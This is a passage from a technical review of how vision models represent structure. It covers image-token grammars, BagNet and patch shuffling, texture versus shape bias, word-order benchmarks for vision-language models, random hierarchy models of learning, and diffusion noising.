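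| Stable Diffusion, 256-pixel crop | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10,400 |

The first six columns of figures are percentages, and the last is an estimate of how often each code in use occurs in SPIN.

The abstract's claim that tokens mostly represent parts depends on purity, which is highest for parts in every row, but mutual information, computed from the same counts, is always lowest there. Neither score is a fair way to compare the levels.

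Purity is easier to achieve when there are fewer labels. If all labels were equally common, a random guess would be right 2.9 per cent of the time for the 34 parts and 0.5 per cent for the 203 sub-parts. Chameleon's purity is 1.5 times this rough baseline for parts and 3.4 times for sub-parts, which suggests that its tokens fit sub-parts better.

Mutual information, by contrast, tends to be too high when codes are rare and there are many labels. A code that occurs only twice, both times in pictures of birds, will seem to predict wings perfectly. The last column of the table suggests that this bias affects the results, since the scores fall with each row as the number of tokens per code rises. Shuffling the labels among the photographs and recalculating would show how much of each score comes from small samples, but the paper reports no such control.

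Both scores also ignore position. A token counts as occurring with "wing" if a wing appears anywhere in the image, so a token from the sky above a bird counts as much as one from its feathers. Showing that tokens represent parts would require checking which tokens fall inside the part outlines that SPIN provides.

### Aligning two vocabularies

GloVe assigns similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Chan and colleagues trained GloVe vectors for image tokens and for caption words, then tested whether the two sets of points had similar shapes. They reduced each set to 256 centres with k-means and used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining distance is 0 for identical shapes and near 1 when almost nothing matches.

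According to the abstract, vision models align with natural languages more closely than with other models, but much less closely than languages align with each other. The average distances on COCO captions do not bear out the second half:

| Comparison | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Natural languages with each other | 0.9653 |
| Chameleon with natural languages | 0.9647 |
| Chameleon with other tokenizers | 0.9770 |

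Chameleon's tokens are slightly closer to the languages than the languages are to one another, but all three numbers are so near 1 that the differences hardly matter.

The first row suggests that the method failed. The COCO captions in the different languages are machine translations of the same sentences, so "dog" and its translations occur in nearly identical contexts, and a measure of shared structure should place the languages close together. It may have failed to do so because Procrustes analysis compares points in fixed pairs, the first with the first and so on, while k-means numbers its centres arbitrarily. The paper describes no step for matching the centres. Without one, the Croatian centre for animals might have been paired with the Polish centre for kitchens.

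A second measure, the directed Hausdorff distance, needs no pairing. It is the largest distance from any point in one set to its nearest neighbour in the other. Chameleon is again closer to the languages (6.56) than they are to each other (9.43), which contradicts the abstract. Because the measure depends on a single outlying point, it is a poor summary of either vocabulary.

### Inducing a grammar

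Grammar induction comes closest to testing structure. A probabilistic context-free grammar attaches a probability to each rule. In the street grammar, suppose Street becomes "House Street" with probability 0.4 and "House" with probability 0.6. A row of two houses then has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. An induction program starts with unnamed symbols and random probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities to make the training sentences as probable as possible. Chan and colleagues used a version called a compound grammar, in which the probabilities also depend on a vector that summarises each sentence.

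They scored each grammar by perplexity, the grammar's average uncertainty about each token, expressed as a number of equally likely choices. A fair die has a perplexity of 6. Perplexity was 25.2 on English COCO captions, 24.7 on German ones, and 672 on COCO image tokens. It ranged from 595 to 739 on the other image collections.

We can't compare 672 with 25 directly, because the vocabularies differ. A better comparison is with the perplexity that token frequencies alone would give, which we can calculate from the reported entropies. (English is missing from the entropy tables, so German takes its place.)

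| | Before training | Frequencies alone | Induced grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| German captions | about 6,300 | 407 | 24.7 |
| COCO image tokens | about 16,000 | 855 | 672 |

Grammar cuts the uncertainty about a German word by a factor of about 16, and the uncertainty about an image token by a factor of less than 1.3. The comparison is rough because the German grammar seems to have used a smaller vocabulary than the entropy calculation did, but the difference is still very large.

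The paper reports that training reduced perplexity by 95.8 per cent for image tokens and 99.6 per cent for text. The similarity is misleading because most of the reduction for image tokens came from learning which codes appear and how often. The image grammar's perplexity started at about 16,000 because this tokenizer has 16,384 codes, but at most 1,024 of them ever appeared.

Chan and colleagues also found that the parse trees for images and text had broadly similar heights and shapes. This is weak evidence of shared structure, since the program builds a tree for any sequence it receives. For English, they compared the program's trees with those of a trained parser and got an F1 score of 49 out of 100, which combines how many of the parser's phrases the program found with how many of the program's phrases were right. They had no correct trees to compare with for images. A useful control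 would be to shuffle the tokens within each image and train again. If perplexity stayed near 672, the grammar would have learned nothing about how the tokens are arranged.

### What a flat sequence hides

These results show that one kind of grammar predicts one tokenizer's sequences poorly. Images could still have a grammar that these tests missed, because the set-up makes structure hard to find.

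When a grid eight tokens wide is read row by row, a wheel covering a 2 × 2 block might occupy positions 3, 4, 11 and 12, with six unrelated tokens in between. A constituent in a context-free grammar must be an unbroken stretch, so no symbol can stand for this wheel alone. If a second wheel sits beside it, the tops of both wheels come before the bottoms in the sequence, and the links between each wheel's halves cross. Chan and colleagues suggest trying grammars that allow crossing links. They also write that most of their analyses do not depend on reading order, which is true of single-token frequencies and part purity but not of grammar.

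*From Pixels to Tokens* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of transformers failing to learn structure that is certainly in their data. The researchers generated grids of zeros and ones in which each cell depended either on the cell a fixed distance above it or on the cell the same distance to its left. Transformers trained on the flattened grids did no better than a model that used only the overall frequencies of zeros and ones. When the researchers first merged frequent neighbours, separately in each direction, even a transformer with a few layers reached the best possible score.

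The image sequences were also short, because the program's memory use grows with the cube of the sequence length. Instead of Chameleon's 1,024 tokens, Chan and colleagues used 32 tokens from a 64 × 64 pixel crop, which may often have shown only part of an object. These sequences were still longer than most captions. Each token describes a tiny square, which makes it more like a letter than a word, so grammars of image tokens are only loosely comparable with grammars of English words.

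"Pictorial Syntax" (Kevin Lande, *Mind & Language*, 2024) argues that we can take the "image grammars" of computer vision as literal grammars, though their form differs markedly from that of sentence grammars. These models set out systematic principles for how parts combine into images. Lande, a philosopher, rejects the common assumption in his field that any way of dividing a picture into parts is as good as another.

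A rule in such a grammar might define a bicycle as two wheels and a frame, with the wheels level, similar in size and on either side of the frame. Like a rule of sentence grammar, it excludes some arrangements of the same parts, but it uses position and size instead of word order. If Lande is right, we would expect image tokens to fit a sentence grammar poorly, so the perplexity of 672 does not count against him. But his argument doesn't show that any trained network has learned such rules. To interpret a failed induction, we would also need to know that the method succeeds on images made from known rules.

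### Merging tokens into larger units

If a single token is more like a letter than a word, merging tokens might produce units more like words. Language models merge text symbols with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a collection of text with a new symbol. It might join "t" and "h", and later "th" and "e".

*Multidimensional Byte Pair Encoding* (Elsner, Usinger and colleagues, 2024) extended the procedure to grids. The method counts both horizontal and vertical neighbours and records their relative position, so each merged token has a shape. The wheel's four tokens could merge into two rows and then into one block, which is impossible in a flat sequence. With 512 merged tokens added, unseen ImageNet images needed 83.7 per cent as many tokens as before. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, 512 merged tokens reduced the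 count to 89.2 per cent, and 2,048 reduced it to 79.8 per cent.

So image tokens repeat in small local patterns, which Huffman coding of single tokens cannot capture. But the savings are modest, and some would occur even in a shuffled grid, because common tokens often land next to each other by chance. One obstacle is synonymy, since several codes may share a meaning such as "blue sky", which splits a common pattern into many rarer ones. When Elsner and colleagues reduced a VQGAN codebook to 128 codes by clustering similar entries, the sequences shrank to 70 per cent of their original length, but the images lost some detail.

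Merged tokens can also help a model answer questions about pictures. Zhang and colleagues added them to Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using Chameleon's tokenizer. Accuracy on VQAv2, a test of visual question answering, rose from 55.4 to 57.1 per cent, and the score on the broader MMBench test rose from 37.6 to 40.9. Performance improved as the merged vocabulary grew to about 8,000 tokens, then fell at 16,000 on every test but one. The model with the largest vocabulary relied more on the original codes.

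*Unified Multimodal Understanding via Byte-Pair Visual Encoding* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, also favours pairs that keep the same relative position from image to image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe the merged tokens as a hierarchical representation that captures increasingly complex patterns. The tokens form a hierarchy because the procedure makes each new one from two older ones, and it would build the same kind of tree from random codes. Better answers to questions don't show whether a merged token covers a wheel or half a wheel and some road. Comparing the merged shapes with SPIN's part outlines, using merges learned from shuffled grids as a baseline, would test that directly.

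## Image classifiers that ignore the arrangement of patches

A visual grammar would help a classifier only if the arrangement of an image's parts carried useful information that the parts alone did not. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a neural network that classifies photographs from small patches and ignores where the patches are. BagNet uses the older bag-of-visual-words method with learned features, and its accuracy came close to that of the ordinary networks of its day.

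### Adding up the evidence from patches

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. The original network has many 3 × 3 convolutions, which mix each position with its neighbours, so each output of the last layer depends on a large part of the image. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of these with 1 × 1 convolutions, which process each position separately. Each output then depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

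The network computes 2,048 numbers for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for every class. The image's score for class *c* is the average over its *N* patches:

$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Here $f(x_p)$ is the feature of patch *p* and $w_c$ holds the classifier's weights for class *c*. BagNet does not sort the patches into a vocabulary of visual words. The invented scores below are for a photograph of a bicycle cut into four patches.

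| Patch | Bicycle | Wheelbarrow |
|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 4 | 2 |
| Back wheel | 4 | 2 |
| Frame | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Moving the frame below the grass changes the order of the rows but not the averages, so the answer is still "bicycle". A picture of four loose wheels would score 4, more than the real bicycle. Brendel and Bethge make the same point with five unconnected wheels.

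BagNet's patches overlap, so cutting up a photograph and rearranging the pieces creates new patches that span the cuts, which can change the score slightly. There is also an arrangement within each patch, since a patch 33 pixels wide can be large enough to contain an eye or a beak.

### Accuracy by patch size

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet. The top-5 figures and ResNet-50's top-1 figure come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The BagNets' top-1 figures come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025).

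| Network | Patch as share of image | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.16% | 70.0 | 41.4 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 0.58% | 80.3 | 55.1 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9 | 76.1 |

Brendel and Bethge themselves report slightly higher top-5 accuracies of 80.5 per cent with 17-pixel patches and 87.6 per cent with 33-pixel patches. The 17-pixel version matched AlexNet, a leading network of 2012. The best earlier systems based on bags of hand-designed features had reached about 75 per cent.

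Because BagNet adds up the scores of individual patches, the researchers could see which patches produced each answer. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It identified book jackets by their lettering and confused them with printed T-shirts. Local details and co-occurrence were enough to classify most ImageNet photographs.

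### How closely ordinary networks resembled BagNet

Brendel and Bethge suggested that ordinary networks worked in much the same way as BagNet. Their evidence was strongest for VGG-16, a network from 2014. The correlation between its class scores and BagNet's was 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. The 33-pixel BagNet also tended to do poorly on the same classes as ordinary networks, although that might be true of any two reasonable classifiers.

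To compare what the networks rely on, the researchers hid the 100 small squares, about 13 per cent of the image, that BagNet scored as most important, and measured how far another network's confidence in its leading class fell. Hiding the squares chosen by the 17-pixel BagNet lowered average confidence to 0.15 for VGG-16 and 0.26 for ResNet-50. Hiding those chosen by the best of four standard methods, all of which had access to the tested network's internals, lowered it to 0.16 and 0.38. BagNet and the other networks evidently relied on the same patches.

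Another test measured interactions between distant patches. In BagNet, the effect of hiding several well-separated patches together is exactly the sum of the effects of hiding each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks. So the better networks of 2019 already resembled BagNet less.

### Shuffling the patches

Researchers can test whether a classifier ignores arrangement by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling them. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, found that DeiT, a vision transformer, kept more of its accuracy on shuffled images than convolutional networks did. Its accuracy rose again when the squares matched the patches the transformer takes as input. Some of the accuracy lost with other grids therefore comes from cutting through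 those patches rather than from losing the arrangement.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) shuffled the patches of photographs from 16 everyday categories and showed the results to 20 people and 12 networks. The table gives some of their accuracies, each as a percentage of the accuracy on the intact photographs.

| | Type | 3 × 3 grid | 6 × 6 grid |
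|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | Convolutional | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | Convolutional | 94 | 62 |
| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional | 80 | 22 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Convolutional | 95 | 65 |
| ViT | Transformer | 93 | 64 |
| DeiT | Transformer | 94 | 73 |
| CLIP | Transformer | 96 | 76 |

Transformers generally do better, but training matters as much as design, since a newer training recipe more than doubles ResNet-50's score on the finer grid. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) reports a similar effect for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Training it on images containing patches from other images made it about as robust to shuffling as Swin, a transformer.

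The comparison with people also depends on how answers are scored. Burgert and colleagues accepted a network's answer only if its probability exceeded 50 per cent. When they took the network's top answer instead, ConvNeXtV2's score on the 6 × 6 grid rose from 65 to 75, almost equal to the human score.

Shuffling complicates the claim that ordinary networks are bags of patches. When images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes were cut into a 6 × 6 grid of squares about 37 pixels wide and the squares were shuffled, a ResNet-50 kept on average only 24 per cent of its accuracy. The BagNet that uses smaller, 33-pixel patches reaches 80 per cent of ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy. The squares must therefore contain enough information to identify most objects, but the ordinary network cannot recover it after shuffling. It may need the original arrangement, or the artificial edges between squares may disrupt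 its predictions. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, and shuffling alone cannot rule it out.

### Unable to use arrangement, or not needing it

A classifier can ignore the arrangement of patches because its design prevents it from using arrangement, or because arrangement helps little in classifying the images it is given. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out that a vision transformer without position vectors gives the same answer for every order of its patches. Like BagNet, such a model ignores arrangement by design. A normal vision transformer receives position vectors and can use arrangement, but doing so may help little on ImageNet.

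ImageNet accuracy doesn't show whether a network has learned how an object's parts fit together or only detects the parts. If every training and test photograph containing wheels and a frame shows a bicycle, a network that has learned their arrangement scores no better than one that hasn't. Telling the two networks apart requires test images that contain the same patches but show different objects.

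Doshi and colleagues made such images with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step. At each step they combined the model's predictions for two arrangements of the same 16 patches, so that one arrangement looked like a wolf, for example, and the other like an elephant. A network scores only if it recognises both objects. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about 1.2 per cent of the time.

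| Network | Training | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Both objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Labels | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images only | 84.1 | 61.1 |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but one recognises three times as many pairs as the other. BagNet's low score shows that details at the borders between neighbouring patches are not enough to solve the task.

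The researchers then restricted DINOv2's self-attention. When they allowed patches in a middle layer to exchange information only with neighbours one or two patches away, the score fell sharply. Allowing exchange only with more distant patches made little difference. So DINOv2 uses the arrangement of patches across the image, even though a classifier could do well on ImageNet without it. This does not show that DINOv2 has learned a grammar, because the test concerns whole objects and, as Doshi and colleagues say, does not directly test how parts combine.

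### Texture against shape

BagNet's success also contributed to a dispute about the kind of local information that networks use. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that convolutional networks rely on texture, such as fur or skin, more than on shape. They tested this with cue-conflict images, made by using style transfer to repaint one picture with the texture of another. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent.

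They showed 1,280 such images to people and to four networks, and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

The bias depended on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81 per cent. BagNet could not adapt in the same way. When trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, its 9-pixel version reached only 10.0 per cent top-5 accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0 per cent.

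A network can have a high shape bias without making good use of arrangement. Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images raised shape bias but had little or no effect on anagram scores. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a network has become worse at using texture, even if it has not become better at using shape.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object that the cue-conflict test biased networks towards texture and people towards shape. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and it often carried colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

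Their own method removes one kind of cue at a time and measures the loss in accuracy. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy with a filter that smooths texture but keeps edges, 92 per cent in greyscale, and 28 per cent after the 6 × 6 shuffle. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on "local shape" and have no inherent texture bias.

The first half of that conclusion is less secure than the second. By the paper's own measures, a filter of almost the same strength left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. Accuracy should fall further when more of the cue is removed. "Local shape" is also an imprecise term for what the shuffle destroys, since each square keeps its internal detail but loses its position relative to the others.

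Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When people named the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape correctly in 4 per cent of images and the texture in 21 per cent. Shape bias does not show how low such figures are because it is a ratio. A network that scores 8 per cent on shape and 2 per cent on texture has the same shape bias as one that scores 80 and 20.

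They built a replacement set from 6,000 images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the right class. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images. However, they chose classes with one especially recognisable cue and aimed for cues that networks recognise about equally well, so a value near one half partly results from these choices. The test also doesn't measure which cue a network would follow if shape and texture conflicted.

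The original observation accurately describes how networks from before 2019 responded to one set of artificial images, but the general claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture does not hold. Kim and colleagues also found that, among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate networks were better at recognising both texture and shape, which suggests that the two are not alternatives.

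### Captions as bags of words

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, may ignore the order of words as well as the arrangement of image patches. In 2023 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether models such as CLIP behave like bags of words. They shuffled the words of captions and the pieces of images in standard tests of matching images to captions, and performance often remained high. Their explanation was that the training task seldom requires word order. CLIP learns to pick the right caption from a batch, and a batch rarely contains the same words in a different order.

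They also built a benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) describes its order test, in which a model must pick the correct caption from a set that includes four scrambled versions. CLIP-type models often chose wrongly. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) argues that CLIP's training can produce a text encoder that matches images well but is insensitive to word order.

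Other researchers objected that a model can solve some of these tests without using the image. Given "a man riding a bicycle" and "a bicycle riding a man", a language model can choose the first because it is more plausible, and it can reject a scrambled caption as ungrammatical. Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues showed in 2023 that models without access to the images could beat vision-language models on such benchmarks. Their replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses a language model to write wrong captions that are fluent and plausible. The objection casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones, because a model that fails a test solvable from text alone has still failed to use word order.

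Winoground, a 2022 benchmark, avoids the problem by pairing two images with two captions made from the same words. Each caption matches only one of the images, so a model gains no advantage by always choosing the more plausible caption. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP-type models score only slightly above chance on it.

Newer chatbots can fail Winoground for other reasons. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) tested versions of two open models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL. When asked which of two images matched a caption, LLaVA nearly always chose the first. It was right 94.7 per cent of the time for one caption and 0.8 per cent for the other, an average of 47.8, slightly worse than guessing. Qwen-VL's accuracy on one part of the test was 71.5 or 42.5 per cent, depending on whether it explained its answer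 before or after giving it. Such scores are weak evidence of whether a model treats a caption as a bag of words.

More capable models still have trouble with order in longer visual sequences. *Order Matters* (2026) tests models on multi-panel Chinese memes. When the researchers shuffled the panels, GPT-5.5 scored about 51 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below its results on correctly ordered memes. Open models often read the shuffled panels from left to right, regardless of the story's order. But each panel is a whole scene, so these results concern the order of events more than the arrangement of parts within an object.

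## A synthetic grammar as a test of learned hierarchy

Nobody knows the correct parse of a photograph, so Chan and colleagues could not check their grammars of image tokens against a right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a grammar first, generating data from it, and testing whether a network trained on the data recovers the grammar's hidden symbols. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of such grammars called the random hierarchy model.

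### How the model makes an input

The random hierarchy model is a context-free grammar with a fixed depth. To make one input, a program picks a class and replaces it with *s* symbols. It then replaces each of those with *s* symbols from the next level down, and so on for *L* levels in total. The network receives the class and the bottom row of $s^L$ symbols, but none of the symbols in between. Each level has its own vocabulary of *v* symbols. Every symbol can expand in *m* equally likely ways, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms.

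Here is one derivation with *s* = 2 and *L* = 3. The names are invented, since the model's own symbols are arbitrary.

| Level | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Class | bicycle |
| 3 | front, back |
| 2 | wheel, handlebar, saddle, wheel |
| 1 | arc spoke, bar grip, pad post, rim hub |

The two wheels expand differently, into "arc spoke" and "rim hub". Either pair could take the other's place without changing the class.

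The program draws the rules at random before training and keeps them fixed. No two symbols at the same level may share an expansion, so anyone who knew the rules could work back from the bottom row to the class.

### How many examples a network needs

Suppose there are ten classes, with *m* = 8, *s* = 2, *L* = 3 and *v* = 16. Each input has 2³ = 8 symbols. Making one takes seven expansions: one for the class, two at the next level and four at the level below. Each expansion has eight options, so every class has 8⁷ = 2,097,152 possible inputs, and the ten classes together have about 21 million. In general, the number of possible inputs per class is

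$$m^{(s^L - 1)/(s - 1)}$$

which grows exponentially with the input length $s^L$.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with a single hidden layer need training data in proportion to the number of possible inputs. Such a network has no intermediate stage at which to replace both "arc spoke" and "rim hub" with one code for "wheel", so what it learns about one combination probably carries over poorly to others. They tested small two-level grammars whose rules use every possible pair of symbols, and they set an easy target, an error rate below 70 per cent of the rate from guessing.

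Networks with more layers than the grammar has levels need far fewer examples, roughly

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

where $n_c$ is the number of classes. In our case this is 10 × 8³ = 5,120, or about 0.02 per cent of the possible inputs. The target here was stricter, an error rate below a tenth of the rate from guessing. A fourth level would raise the number of examples to 40,960, but it would raise the number of possible inputs per class to about 35 trillion.

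Deep networks trained in a regime where their internal features barely change also needed exponentially many examples, even when their design matched the tree. Depth alone therefore does not reduce the number of examples needed.

### Finding synonyms by counting

A network can discover synonyms because they relate to the class in the same way. The table below gives invented counts of how often three pairs appear at the start of an input, in a training set with bicycles and tractors.

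| First pair | Inputs that start with it | Share that are bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| arc spoke | 100 | 71% |
| rim hub | 100 | 74% |
| bar grip | 100 | 38% |

The class affects whether an input starts with a wheel, but the choice between "arc spoke" and "rim hub" for that wheel is random and independent of the class. With unlimited data, bicycles would therefore make up the same share of the inputs that start with each pair. This is the distributional hypothesis again, with the class label as the context.

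With limited data, a learner can group the pairs correctly only if the sampling error is smaller than the real differences between non-synonyms. We can estimate both for the case with ten classes:

- **Real differences.** The rules allow 8 × 16 = 128 different pairs at the bottom level. Three choices lead from a class to its first pair, with eight options each, which gives 512 routes, or four per pair on average. Because the rules are random, the number of routes to a pair typically varies by about √4 = 2, or 50 per cent of the average.
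- **Sampling error.** Among *P* training examples, about *P*/1,280 belong to a given class and start with a given pair (10 classes × 128 pairs = 1,280). The typical relative error of that count is $1/\sqrt{P/1280}$.

The two are equal when *P*/1,280 = 4, so *P* = 5,120, as before. In general, the calculation sets $m^L/(mv)$ equal to $P/(n_c m v)$. The vocabulary size cancels, so it does not appear in the formula for $P^*$. The argument is approximate and works best when *m* and $n_c$ are large.

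Once a layer has given synonyms the same code, the input effectively shrinks from eight symbols to four. The next layer can repeat the process on those four, and the layer after that on two. A clustering program that compared each pair's full list of class shares could identify the synonyms from about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples, or roughly 1,600 here. It is not yet known whether ordinary training can match that.

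Cagnetta and colleagues also ran a control that removed these clues, using rules under which every group of symbols is equally common in every class, at every position and level. The hierarchy was still there, but deep networks matched to the tree did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. The networks evidently learn the hierarchy from simple correlations between small parts and the label, rather than detecting it directly, and fail when those correlations are missing.

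### Measuring insensitivity to synonyms

A network could classify the inputs well without grouping synonyms inside its layers. To check, the researchers swapped synonyms and measured how far the features moved:

$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(P_l x) \rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(y) \rVert^2 \rangle}$$

$f_k(x)$ denotes the features of input *x* at layer *k*, $P_l x$ is the same input with its level-*l* groups replaced by random synonyms, *y* is an unrelated input, and the angle brackets denote averages. If the swap moves the features by an average squared distance of 2, and the features of unrelated inputs are an average squared distance of 20 apart, the sensitivity is 0.1. A value of 0 means the swap doesn't change the layer's features.

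The second layer's sensitivity to synonyms fell as the training set grew. For grammars with different depths and vocabularies, the curves coincided once the researchers divided the size of the training set by $n_c m^L$. So the networks became insensitive to synonyms at about the same training set size at which they learned the task. In a grammar with three levels, the networks were insensitive to level-1 synonyms from the second layer onwards and to level-2 synonyms from the third.

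With this synthetic data, the network's layers mirror the grammar. Running the same test on photographs would require a list of visual synonyms compiled independently of the network, which rules out k-means clusters of the network's own features.

### Blank space and small deformations

The symbols in the original model always occupy fixed positions, whereas a dog in an image is still a dog if its ear moves by a few pixels. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds blank symbols to the grammar. Each meaningful symbol sits in a small block with $s_0$ blanks and can take any position in the block without affecting the class. With *s* = 2, *L* = 3 and one blank per symbol, an input has 64 positions, and only eight of them carry information.

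This change helps explain an earlier finding about real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, networks whose outputs change less when an image is slightly stretched or warped make fewer errors. In the artificial data, networks learned to ignore small shifts at the same training-set size at which they learned to ignore synonyms. Their accuracy therefore rose with their insensitivity to shifts, as it does on CIFAR-10, even though it was learning the hierarchy that made the classification possible.

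Blanks also increase the amount of data needed. For a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, the amount grows by a factor of about $(s_0 + 1)^2$, regardless of depth. For a similar network with separate weights at each position, the factor is about $(s_0 + 1)^L$. With one blank per symbol ($s_0 = 1$) and six levels ($L = 6$), these factors are 4 and 64.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

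Networks can also learn the grammar without class labels. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of a sequence from all the others. In this task, the useful correlations are between the last symbol and earlier groups of symbols. They weaken with every extra branch of the tree between the two, so hidden symbols higher in the tree take more data to discover.

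The theory gives different requirements for the two designs. A transformer needs about $v m^{2\ell+1}/(1-f)$ examples to discover hidden symbols up to $\ell$ levels above the input, and a convolutional network needs about $v m^{\ell+2}/(1-f)$. Here $f = m/v^{s-1}$ is the share of all possible groups that the rules allow. With *v* = 16, *m* = 4 and *s* = 2, the formulas give these approximate numbers:

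| Levels above the input | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

The convolutional network has the advantage because it can apply a rule learned at one position at every other position. In experiments, the errors of both designs fell at about the predicted rates. A network with the same local connections but separate weights at each position improved as fast as the convolutional network at first, then slowed to the transformer's rate, which suggests that the shared weights cause the advantage.

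Cagnetta and colleagues also found that once a network had learned a level of the hierarchy, replacing a hidden symbol at that level changed the last layer's features much more than keeping the symbol but expanding it differently. The features therefore came to represent the hidden symbol more than its particular expansion, one level at a time.

The comparison favours convolutional networks by design, because each filter covered exactly one of the grammar's groups at a time. The transformer had to learn where the groups were, and it lacked the small feedforward networks that ordinary transformers contain. The researchers suggest that trees of varying shape might suit transformers better.

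### A proof of layer-by-layer learning

The formula $P^* \approx n_c m^L$ came from experiments and an approximate argument. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn such a grammar from about $m^L$ examples, apart from factors that grow much more slowly.

Their proof covers a network trained one layer at a time, from the input upwards. The bottom layer learns to predict the class from the first group of symbols alone. Its predictions are poor, but the best one it can make is the group's list of class probabilities, which is identical for synonyms. The next layer receives these lists as its symbols and repeats the process on larger groups. The bottom layer, where the link to the class is weakest, uses most of the data. Between layers, a fixed random transformation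 pushes the representations of non-synonyms further apart, which stops small errors from building up.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The designer of the network knows *s* and can match the network to the tree.
- Every symbol has the same number of equally likely expansions, and no two symbols share an expansion.
- No legal group is too rare.
- Groups that are not synonyms differ detectably in their class probabilities.

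Ren and colleagues show that the last condition very probably holds when the rules are chosen at random in a suitable way. Their proof does not cover training all layers together, which is the normal practice. Nor does it show that shallow networks need exponentially more examples than deep ones, a claim that still relies on experiments and approximate arguments.

### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

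These results concern artificial data. To connect them with photographs, researchers have used diffusion models, the image generators behind Doshi and colleagues' test pictures. During training, a program mixes each photograph $x_0$ with random noise *η*:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \eta$$

The value of $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the time *t* runs from 0 to *T*. When it is 0.25, a pixel with the value 0.8 becomes 0.4 plus 0.87 times a random number. By time *T*, almost nothing of the photograph remains. The network learns to undo this process in small steps. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and works back to time 0.

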